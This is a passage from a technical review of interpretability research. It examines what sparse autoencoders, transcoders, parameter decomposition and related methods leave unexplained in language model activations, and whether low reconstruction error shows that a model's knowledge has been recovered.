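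The two kinds of transcoder can also give conflicting accounts of what a model has learned. In the MIT software licence, the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" are followed by "sell", which Gemma 2 2B predicts with near certainty. The CLT graph runs almost straight from the individual words to the answer, which looks like pure memorisation. With per-layer transcoders, the answer comes partly from general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Those features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and weakening them made the model predict "selling". The researchers found no equivalent features in the CLT. They favour the per-layer account but accept that it could be wrong, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Someone reading only the CLT graph would conclude that the model had memorised the sentence and would miss grammar that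 it applies elsewhere.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a related failure. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show lookup tables instead. A reader could find every part of the calculation and still not see the method, as with the curved concepts that SAEs split across many features.

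#### Checking a graph against the model

The remedy is to change something in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts, and the measured effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. They point out that part of this agreement is to be expected, because with attention fixed, suppressing a feature is nearly certain to weaken the features it feeds directly. The real test is whether the effects further along the chain also appear.

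The researchers made matching changes to the original model and to the local replacement model and compared how their activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4, and both measures got worse with each further layer. An error node contributes to this because it keeps its recorded value even when the computation that produced it would have changed. For the large mismatches in size, the researchers mainly suspect the rescaling, which the local replacement model also holds fixed.

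Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but the shifts matched slightly less well in direction and much less well in size.

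## Why a small error does not show that the knowledge was found

A decomposition can rebuild an activation accurately without having a feature for any of the concepts in it. People can therefore easily mistake a low reconstruction error for good coverage of the concepts, and nobody can measure that coverage in a language model.

The two already come apart when concepts differ in frequency, as in the invented example where 1% of concepts made up 78% of occurrences. They can also come apart when every concept is common. Suppose a token contains 3 units of "French text" and 2 of "legal contract", whose directions are at right angles. A dictionary could have one feature pointing midway between the two, (French + legal) ÷ √2, and another pointing along their difference, (French − legal) ÷ √2. Then

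3 × French + 2 × legal = 3.54 × midway + 0.71 × difference

The reconstruction is exact and uses two features, as the right dictionary would, but neither feature means "French" or "legal". Only the sparsity limit favors the right dictionary, because this one needs two active features instead of one for a token in French text that isn't a contract. If the two concepts usually occur together, such tokens are rare and the limit makes little difference.

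### Activations with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) counts how many features SAEs recover from artificial activations. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 features from a fixed set of 3,200 random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 slots, enough to represent every feature, and a target L0 (the average number of slots active per activation) of 20.

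In the version where every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. One of them, BatchTopK, limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. Only 3 of the true features had a learned direction in BatchTopK with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features, perhaps because its stricter limit allowed fewer alternative solutions.

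In the other version, some features were about 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The rarity of most features explains much of this second result. With these frequencies, a perfect dictionary of only the most common 12.5% of features would explain about 71% of the variance, so recovering 9% of the features is not far below what we should expect. The version with equally common features is stronger evidence, because the SAEs there explained two thirds of the variance with directions that matched almost none of the true ones.

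The artificial activations had only 100 dimensions, which made the task harder than it is with real activations. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 of them at once interfere far more than they would in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. But the features also occurred independently of each other, which Korznikov and colleagues think made the task easier.

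*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others occur only when a more general one does, as "dog" implies "animal". The SAEs that explained the most variance were poor at recovering the true features. They used matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts it from the activation before choosing the next. With the features packed into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because overlapping directions gave matching pursuit more ways to fit an activation with the wrong features.

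In the same test, Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries, were best at recovery despite their poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues ran the four designs from their own study on this benchmark, with their own settings and a different measure of recovery, and Matryoshka came last. In that run, at the lower of two sparsity settings, the designs ranked in the same order by variance explained as by recovery. A lower error can therefore go with better recovery, but whether it does depends on the designs compared and the measure of recovery.

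### SAEs with random parts

Since nobody knows the true features of a real model, Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when part of it cannot learn properly. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 74,000 features each, and restricted one part in each of three ways:

- Frozen directions: the decoder directions stay at random values, drawn to follow the overall statistics of real activations.
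- Frozen encoder: the pattern that triggers each feature is random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- Soft-frozen directions: the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing is the accuracy of a detector that uses only the one or five most useful features. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts about it.

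| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's features were also nearly as easy to interpret, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 on an automated test of their written explanations.

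Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever restricted version did best on each measure, and no single version came close to it on all of them. In their appendix, which repeats the comparison across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs are significantly ahead in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

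The soft-frozen SAE is also not purely random, because its directions have plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point, whereas chance would give about 0.02.

Even so, an SAE with frozen random directions did almost as well as a trained one at single-feature probing. With 74,000 features to choose from, some will fit a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. They recommend training restricted versions alongside any new design for comparison.

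SAEs can also score well on networks that have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026) compares SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on versions with random weights. In many settings, the two groups had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores. A random transformer still passes on information about its input text, so an interpretable feature may describe that text rather than anything the model learned.

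### Problems with the benchmarks

Because error is a limited guide, researchers have developed other tests, and many researchers use the collection in *SAEBench* (2025). In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of its measures by repeating each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking the scores as SAEs trained, and checking some against artificial data with known features.

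Two of the six tests failed. The first checks whether removing features can correct a biased classifier, and is based on the method Marks and colleagues used to separate professors from nurses. The second checks whether removing the features for one category damages the detector for that category but not the detectors for similar ones. When the tests removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, although training should improve an SAE. On artificial data, the first test also ranked a perfect dictionary, made of the true features, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. This does not undo the original result, where a person chose which features to remove, but it makes the automated score a poor way to rank SAEs.

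Probing held up best, but with 16 features per detector, almost every SAE identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A dictionary can therefore detect a concept that researchers name in advance even if its features only roughly match the true ones.

Squared reconstruction error distinguished the SAEs more clearly and consistently than any of the audited measures. This makes it attractive to researchers comparing designs, but a measure can be very repeatable without showing whether the features are the right ones.

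### Dictionaries that change between training runs

If an SAE found the model's own list of concepts, training it again from a different random start should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

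They then trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the features in any one were absent from all eight others. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so some features must be much more likely to reappear than others. Some of the features that appeared only once were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single SAE therefore probably lacks interpretable features that another run would have found.

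Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared were active less than half as often as the most stable ones, and their explanations were more often about word fragments. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing the most stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

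The directions of the unstable features together filled much the same region of activation space in each run, but each SAE seemed to divide it up differently. If that region holds knowledge, every dictionary probably contains it in some form, but a reader would find different features depending on the run. Like rare features in general, these features can matter to a scientist despite their low average impact.

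Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs, so the reconstruction error would not show which kind of SAE a reader has.

### A feature that misses cases

A feature can appear in every run and have a clear explanation, yet stay inactive on some cases that fit the explanation because a more specific feature has absorbed them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most of the S words they tried but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear probe could detect that it begins with S.

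The same SAE has a feature for the word "short". Its direction overlaps only slightly with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main S feature does. But it was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off made the model worse at naming the first letter. After the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

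Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, as merging does, because "short" then activates one feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not get rid of it.

Someone who read only the S feature would conclude that the model does not know how "short" begins. The mistake is easy to notice with spelling. But suppose a feature marked drugs that damage the liver and was inactive on one such drug because that drug had its own feature. A reader would have no reason to suspect that the model had linked that drug to liver damage.

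### When the remainder is harmless, or understood later

The opposite mistake is to assume that whatever a decomposition leaves out must be important. Small networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, show why this can be wrong. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers a and b and wraps around at 113. They found that the network places numbers on circles and gives each possible answer c a score close to

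score(c) = Σ α_k × cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

The sum runs over only five values of k, called frequencies, and the α_k are constants. Every cosine is largest when c is the right answer. At a single frequency, the cosine for the right answer is only about 0.0015 larger than for the next best, but different wrong answers come close at different frequencies, so adding the cosines widens the gap.

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the real scores with those from the formula, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained part had been making the network's predictions slightly worse. In the same kind of test on language models, discarding the reconstruction error makes predictions worse.

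The formula still left a step unexplained. The network's MLP combines information about a and b into something that depends on their sum, but the analysis did not fully explain how its neurons do this. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained it for closely related networks. With w = 2πk ÷ 113, their explanation rests on the identity

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ × |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

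Here ReLU sets negative values to zero, and φ runs once around a circle. Each neuron has its own value of φ and computes roughly the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, so the sum over all neurons approximates the integral. The last factor on the right is the cosine, which is largest for the correct answer.

This explanation did not depend on a more accurate reconstruction. Researchers could already describe the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computed one from the other. An error figure doesn't measure that kind of gap, just as an attribution graph with no error can show the wrong mechanism. Both results also come from a task with only 12,769 possible inputs and a known right answer, which makes it far easier than in a language model to tell whether the unexplained part matters.

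### What an error figure can support

A low error does rule out some omissions. If a concept is present on a share p of tokens at strength a, and the reconstruction misses it completely, it adds about p × a² to the average squared error, provided its direction is at right angles to the rest of the error. A missing concept therefore cannot be more common than

p = average squared error ÷ a²

Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100 and the concept has strength 3. An FVU of 0.2 means an average squared error of 20, so the SAE could be missing the concept even if it were present on every token. With an FVU of 0.01, the SAE could still be missing a concept present on up to about 11% of tokens. To rule out a missing concept that occurs once in a million tokens, the FVU would have to be below about 0.0000001, far lower than the FVU of any SAE discussed so far.

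This limit applies only to concepts missing from the reconstruction. A concept that the SAE reconstructs through merged or absorbed features adds no error, but it may still have no feature that a reader would recognise. A lower error is more informative when comparing two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same layer with the same L0, because the one with the lower error has probably captured more of the activation with the same number of active features. Even then, the claim that a particular feature is the model's own needs further evidence, such as finding the feature again in a second training run or changing it in the model and checking the effect.

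## Ways to shrink the remainder or search it

An SAE can miss a concept because its training text rarely mentions it, because the training objective rewards something else, or because the encoder picks the wrong features. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat these as separate problems, and most attempts to improve SAEs address one of them. Other methods decompose something else, such as the weights or the changes from further training, or don't use a dictionary.

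### Training on narrower text

Researchers can make a rare concept more common by choosing the text an SAE trains on. If medical text makes up 1% of the usual training data, a concept that occurs only in medical text becomes a hundred times as common when the SAE trains on medical text alone. If it used to occur once in a billion tokens, it would now occur once in ten million, and by the threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured, a dictionary with about ten million live features could include it.

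One difficulty in training specialised SAEs is finding enough text on the right subject. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and found 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a large public collection of web pages. They then continued training a general SAE, with 16,384 features, on that text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching for shared words, which produced SAEs that did poorly on physics questions written in a different style from the papers. SAEs trained on the results of either search preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than an SAE that continued training on the whole collection.

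To check whether rarer concepts had gained features, they counted a token as represented if it was among the ten tokens made most likely by at least one feature. The specialised SAE represented clearly more of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of which were physics terms. This measures coverage only roughly, because it misses concepts that no single token names.

Muhamed and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Marks and colleagues corrected a classifier that used gender to tell professors from nurses. They used five biographies as examples to retrieve eight million tokens, then used those tokens to specialise the SAEs for Pythia-70M. The table gives accuracy on whichever of the four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses) was classified least accurately. The last column gives this accuracy after they retrained the corrected classifier on the original,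 biased biographies.

| SAEs | Features in each SAE | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

After retraining, specialising the SAEs gives almost no advantage at full dictionary size but still gives a large one with the smaller dictionaries. This suggests that specialising matters most when a dictionary has far too few features for the model, which is probably the normal situation for a frontier model. The specialised SAEs also had more active features (908 against 602 above a low threshold), and these accounted for some of the effect that had previously come from error nodes. However, an automated search chose which features to remove, using labelled data on gender, so the experiment doesn't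 show that a person would have found those features.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions with answers, some 50 million tokens, mostly from entrance exams. These SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every level of sparsity. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and for an enzyme test that distinguishes species of bacteria, while the examples from a Gemma Scope SAE included features for the word "often" and for "a" and "an". Part of the gain in explained variance is probably because the medical SAEs had trained on exam questions in a fixed format and the Gemma Scope SAEs had not.

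The researchers conclude from the smaller and less predictable error described earlier that reasonably sized SAEs can learn all the features a domain requires. Their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens appears only about five times in 50 million, so the SAE could miss it without any visible effect on the error. Exam questions also mostly cover what doctors already know, so they may not prompt the model to use anything else it has learned about medicine.

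### Changing what training rewards

An SAE normally minimises its average loss. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average with a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the tokens with the largest losses:

tilted loss = (1 ÷ t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss on each token))

If four tokens have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is 3.67 when t is 1 and 4.86 when t is 10, close to the largest loss. With a large t, training therefore focuses mainly on the worst reconstructions.

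They first tested this on a tiny model trained on children's stories, with a dictionary of 64 features. The tilted loss lowered the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. When they applied it to the physics SAEs, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens with features, and an AI model's written explanations predicted the features' activity more accurately. Specialising the SAEs with the ordinary loss had not made them easier to interpret. But the tilted loss produced broader features, which are better for detecting a concept than for changing it precisely. It also takes more computation and can make training unstable.

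A tilted loss can only help with concepts that cause a large error when they occur. In the French contract example, a missing "deadline" feature adds 0.25 to the squared error, so a token with that concept would get little extra weight, while garbled text might get a lot.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, change the objective for a different reason: an SAE can reconstruct an activation exactly and still get the strengths of its concepts wrong. In one example, three concepts share two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. Their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the right directions then gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This reconstructs the activation exactly, but the second concept, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, which is the weakest, and the third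 is missing. Cui and colleagues prove that in their setting an SAE fully recovers the concepts only if they are so rare that two are almost never present at once.

Their remedy weights each dimension of the activation separately in the reconstruction error, with smaller weights for dimensions that many concepts share. Since they can't observe the concepts, they assume that a dimension with high variance carries few of them. On Pythia-160M, the weighted SAEs' features were easier to interpret at all twelve layers, and the average automated score rose from about 76% to 80%.

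The weights make features cleaner where the activation is already easy to read, and probably leave a larger error where concepts crowd together. They do not favour rare concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues also caution that the proofs assume the encoder and decoder share weights, which limits how far the proofs apply to real SAEs.

### A second SAE for the first one's error

Another approach keeps the existing SAE unchanged and trains a second one to predict its error, a technique called boosting. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, use it to adapt a general SAE to a new subject. The second SAE reads the activation x and learns to output the first one's error e. Adding the two outputs gives a better reconstruction:

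x ≈ x̂ + ê

Here ê is the predicted error. The second SAE has no constant offset, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction on tokens where none of its features are active.

For each subject, they trained a second SAE with only 1,024 features on a billion tokens of text. The table shows results for layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, where the first SAE was trained on educational web pages.

| Text | Variance explained by the first SAE | With the second SAE | Active features per token |
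|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 47 → 52 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 56 → 61 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 57 → 62 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 | 58 → 63 |

With about five more active features per token, the error fell by a third on chemistry and by half on Russian. On ordinary web text, none of the second SAEs for chemistry, Russian or UN debates lowered the variance explained by more than 0.002. Keeping the loss this small required long training, as second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower the variance explained on general text by as much as 31%.

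Retraining the first SAE on chemistry text explained more of the variance there (0.837), but its score on general text fell from 0.719 to 0.448, which someone interested only in chemistry might accept. Boosting instead gives a searcher a short list of features that the first SAE was missing, including ones for oxygen in chemical contexts and for the formation of large molecular assemblies. The first SAE's closest features to the oxygen one were for numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Explanations of the new features also predicted those features' activity better (0.75) than explanations of a sample of the first SAE's features predicted theirs (0.67). But chemists already know about oxygen, so a concept missing from the first SAE's dictionary isn't necessarily new to people.

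With the second SAE, the variance explained on these four kinds of text was between 0.70 and 0.77, close to the 0.72 that the first SAE reached on general text. Allowing the second SAE fifty active features instead of five raised the variance explained on UN debates only from 0.774 to 0.798. Boosting seems to remove most of the extra error on unfamiliar text but not the error that SAEs have on all text.

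*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies boosting without limiting it to one subject area. Each SAE in a sequence trains on what the earlier ones left unexplained. SAEs that are trained separately and then combined learn many of the same features. Training them in sequence avoids some of this duplication, but the SAEs have to run one after another, and each adds its own active features for someone to read. Engels and colleagues also found a limit to what a second SAE can recover when they trained new SAEs on the two parts of an SAE's error.

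### Better encoding and dense channels

Better encoders have done little to shrink the remainder so far, though they should be enough if the dictionary already contains the right features. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a token-by-token search, which lowered the error only slightly. They suspect that the search mainly corrects easy linear errors, such as feature strengths that are slightly too low.

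Engels and colleagues also found that SAEs for the three components of the residual stream (the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output) could each predict between 6% and 10% of the whole error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They think this could help with tracing computations, since part of an error node would then have a known source, though most of it still would not.

Engels and colleagues did not test the dense side channel they suggested. In its simplest form, it would change the reconstruction to

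x̂ = Dh + b + UVx

The matrix V reduces the activation to a few numbers, and U turns them back into a vector. There must be far fewer of these numbers than the activation has dimensions, or the channel could copy the whole activation without the features. By the earlier estimates, such a channel could remove at most the 0.064 of linear error in the floor, which would reduce the FVU at 10 million features from about 0.20 to 0.14.

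Adding a channel for the dense signal to an SAE would improve the reconstruction, but it would not directly teach a reader anything more, because the channel's numbers have no labels. It could still help by freeing features that the SAE had been using to approximate that signal. But in the closest existing test, researchers added a linear connection to transcoders for GPT-2, and the replacement score did not improve.

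### Decomposing the weights

The methods so far describe activations, which depend on the text that researchers run through the model. Parameter decomposition instead writes each weight matrix as a sum of many simple pieces, and looks for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces on any one input. Because attention is also computed with weight matrices, the method could in principle explain the attention steps that attribution graphs usually leave out.

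If the pieces add up to the original weights, nothing is missing from the total. Error appears when researchers keep only the pieces that the method marks as important for an input, and it is measured by the damage to the model's predictions instead of by reconstruction error. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that randomly reducing or removing the pieces marked as unimportant raised a language model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. This lowers the probability of the correct token by about 12% on (geometric) average. The original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after only about 27% of its training.

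Random removal is a fairly weak test, because it may never try a harmful combination. The researchers also searched for the removals that would do the most damage. The decomposition held up reasonably well after about 20 steps of this search and failed badly after 160. If the pieces marked as unimportant played no part, removing them in any way should make no difference. The failure means that some of them do matter in combination, though a long enough search may also find combinations that have nothing to do with how the model normally works. The paper leaves open how well a decomposition should withstand such a search.

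For extracting knowledge, the pieces marked as unimportant are this method's unexplained remainder. A mechanism that the model uses only for a rare disease is always present in the weights, but nothing in the method favors separating it from the others unless the training text includes cases that need it. The method therefore probably still has trouble with rarely used mechanisms.

### Modelling only what changed

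Instead of decomposing a whole model, a researcher can decompose the difference between two versions of it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained further to reason at length before answering. For each layer they trained a small transcoder T so that

MLP of the original + T ≈ MLP of the reasoning model

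The rest of the combined model, including attention, comes from the reasoning model. The transcoders, called adapters, only have to supply what the further training changed in the MLPs, which proved much easier than imitating a whole MLP. The adapters averaged between 0.1 and 10 active features per token in each layer, whereas ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200.

Even so, they reproduced most of the change. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's.

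| Model | Disagreement with the reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the original MLPs | 28.5% |
| Same, with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
| Same, with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| Same, with the MLPs retrained directly | 8.5% |

The last row is a practical limit for the adapters, since Hu and colleagues retrained those MLPs without a sparsity constraint on less text than DeepSeek used. The combined models also wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its accuracy gains on maths and science tests.

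An AI model then sorted a sample of 7,000 adapter features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, 37% responded to technical content in maths, science and code, and only 8.6% related directly to reasoning. The researchers suggest that the further training may have added more subject knowledge than reasoning skill, though they consider the count a rough measure. They also traced the habit of writing words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features more than halved the answers' length without lowering accuracy on three of the four tests.

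This search is narrower than reading a complete dictionary, because every feature describes computation that the further training changed. It would be especially useful for finding out what a model had learned from further training on new experimental data. But a feature can respond to a concept that the original model already had, and people may already know what the model newly learned. The search also doesn't cover the rest of what the original model knew, and the adapters leave out any changes to attention and to the way the model represents its input tokens. Restoring the reasoning model's versions of those two parts had already reduced the disagreement from 39.2% to 28.5%, so they account for a sizeable part of the difference.

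### Asking questions in plain language

Some researchers have trained language models to answer questions about another network's activations. The trained model receives an activation in place of some of its input tokens, along with a question such as "What is this text about?" They train it on activations for which they already know the right answer. This method doesn't require a dictionary, so a concept doesn't need its own feature to appear in the model's answers.

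A reader of this kind never rebuilds the activation, so it has no reconstruction error. If it described the French contract as "a legal agreement in French", there would be nothing to subtract from (3, 1.6, 1.3), and no number would show that it had left out the deadline. What it omits also depends on the questions, since it might have mentioned the deadline if asked about dates. Its answers may include plausible guesses based on general knowledge about contracts rather than information from the activation. An SAE's features can mislead too, but its reconstruction error at least measures how much of the activation they fail to account for.

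Researchers can measure a reader's accuracy on questions with known answers, as they can with a linear probe. They could also train a model to conceal a fact and check whether the reader's answers reveal it. Neither test measures how much the reader omits about subjects no one thought to ask about. Researchers could get a reconstruction error by training another network to rebuild the activation from the reader's answers and comparing the result with the original. This error would probably be large, because a short answer can't specify the thousands of numbers in an activation. Much of the error might also be detail that no one needs.

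### Using a large error as a signal

An SAE's error is hard to interpret, but its size is easy to compute for every token, so it might help show where the dictionary is missing something. Small and large SAEs have high error on mostly the same tokens, so a small SAE could use little compute to scan a large collection of text for passages that deserve a closer look.

Many of those passages would be false leads. The first SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B left almost two thirds of the variance on Japanese text unexplained, but only because its training text contained so little Japanese. The scrambled malware request also produced many error nodes, probably because its text was unusual.

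A better signal might be an error larger than the length regression of Engels and colleagues predicts. Concepts that occur once in millions of tokens would rarely have appeared among the 150,000 activations used to fit that regression, so its predictions could not account for them. In the earlier example with an average squared error of 20, a missing concept of strength 3 would add about 9 to the error on its token, which would stand out if the predictions were usually off by less than 9. A weak concept such as "deadline" would add too little to be noticed.

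Muhamed and colleagues doubt that error nodes are a good way to detect rare concepts, because an error node doesn't distinguish one kind of rare feature from another. They suggest labelling the features associated with rare concepts in advance and investigating whenever one is strongly active. This suits a safety team watching for a known danger, but someone looking for an unknown concept has no feature to label. They could instead collect the passages with unexpectedly large errors and train a second SAE on the error there. Koriagin and colleagues chose their subjects in advance, but their method doesn't require that. The second SAE would need many examples of each concept, so a concept that appears in only a few of the collected passages would probably still get no feature.

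## Whether novel knowledge is likely to sit in the remainder

Training a second SAE on the error, or collecting the passages where the error is largest, makes most sense if novel knowledge is concentrated in what the first SAE missed. Coverage, the share of concepts that have a feature, would then have to be lower for concepts people do not know than for concepts they do.

The claim that novel concepts are more likely than others to be missing from a dictionary is stronger than the claim that the dictionary lacks most of them. In the earlier example, a model represents a billion concepts and the dictionary has features for ten million, or 1%. Suppose that people do not know a thousand of the billion. At the same coverage, the dictionary would have features for about 10 of them. If it had features for 100, it would still lack 90% of the novel concepts, but its coverage of them would be ten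 times the average, so the stronger claim would be false. A reader would also be more likely to find a novel concept in the dictionary, where one feature in 100,000 would be novel, than among the missing concepts, where about one in 1.1 million would be.

SAE training uses no information about what people know, so novelty can affect coverage only through properties that correlate with it. Whether novel knowledge is likely to sit in the remainder therefore depends on whether the things that make people miss a concept also make an SAE miss it. If rarity is the only such thing, SAEs cover novel concepts as well as equally rare known ones, and a larger dictionary or more specialised training text would help with both. If novel concepts are also harder for an SAE to represent for some other reason, SAEs would cover them less well than known concepts of the same frequency.

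### What could make coverage lower

People tend to notice common patterns first, so the ones they have missed are probably rarer on average and less likely to get a feature.

Researchers usually train SAEs for language models on web pages or chatbot conversations, which could make this worse. A model that has learned an unknown regularity about metal alloys may use it only when working on a hard problem about alloys, and this training text might contain almost no such problems.

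A new insight may also be a chain of steps instead of one concept. If each step independently has a 90% chance of having a feature, a five-step chain has a feature for every step only 59% of the time. Attention may carry out some of the steps, and most decompositions leave it out. This makes novel knowledge more likely than known knowledge to sit in the remainder only if novel insights involve longer chains. That seems plausible, since people have probably found many of the short ones already.

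Finally, the dictionary might contain a feature for a novel concept that researchers then discard. If they keep only the features whose written explanations predict their activity well, a feature for something nobody has named is likely to get a vague explanation and a low score. Such a feature is not in the unexplained remainder, but researchers still miss it. This filtering is the only step at which human knowledge directly affects the result.

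### Error on unfamiliar inputs

If SAEs describe unusual inputs less well, they may also miss whatever a model knows about them. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million weights, on simple children's stories written by another model. The stories contained essentially no typos, and the model read them one character at a time, so typos were new to it. They then trained an SAE on each layer's activations and gave the model stories with typos in a growing share of the words.

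The number of different features active over a passage rose almost in proportion to the share of words with typos. When every word had one, it was nearly 30% higher than on clean text. To capture both this and the reconstruction error, Suresh and colleagues defined an energy score for each activation:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ s + Σ h_i × log((1 − p_i) ÷ p_i)

Here s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, h_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor, and the second is large when rarely active features are strongly active.

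| Model | Text | Mean energy score | Change from clean stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | Clean stories | 527.9 | |
| Small GPT-2 | Stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 | +8% |
| Small GPT-2 | Modern poetry | 558.0 | +6% |
| Small GPT-2 | Shakespeare | 600.4 | +14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean stories | 771.8 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stories with typos in 80% of the words | 858.9 | +11% |

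Suresh and colleagues report higher reconstruction error on Shakespeare and poetry, but their score combines that error with a term for unusual feature activity, so it does not show how much higher the error was. If s and the squared error are on the same scale, the error term is about 1 for a typical activation from the training data, so nearly all of a score above 500 would come from unusual feature activity. The study also used only SAEs that can activate any number of features. A TopK SAE activates a fixed number, so on unusual text more of the difference would probably end up in its error. The boosting study by Koriagin and colleagues gives clearer evidence about the error alone, because its first SAE did far worse on Japanese than on general text.

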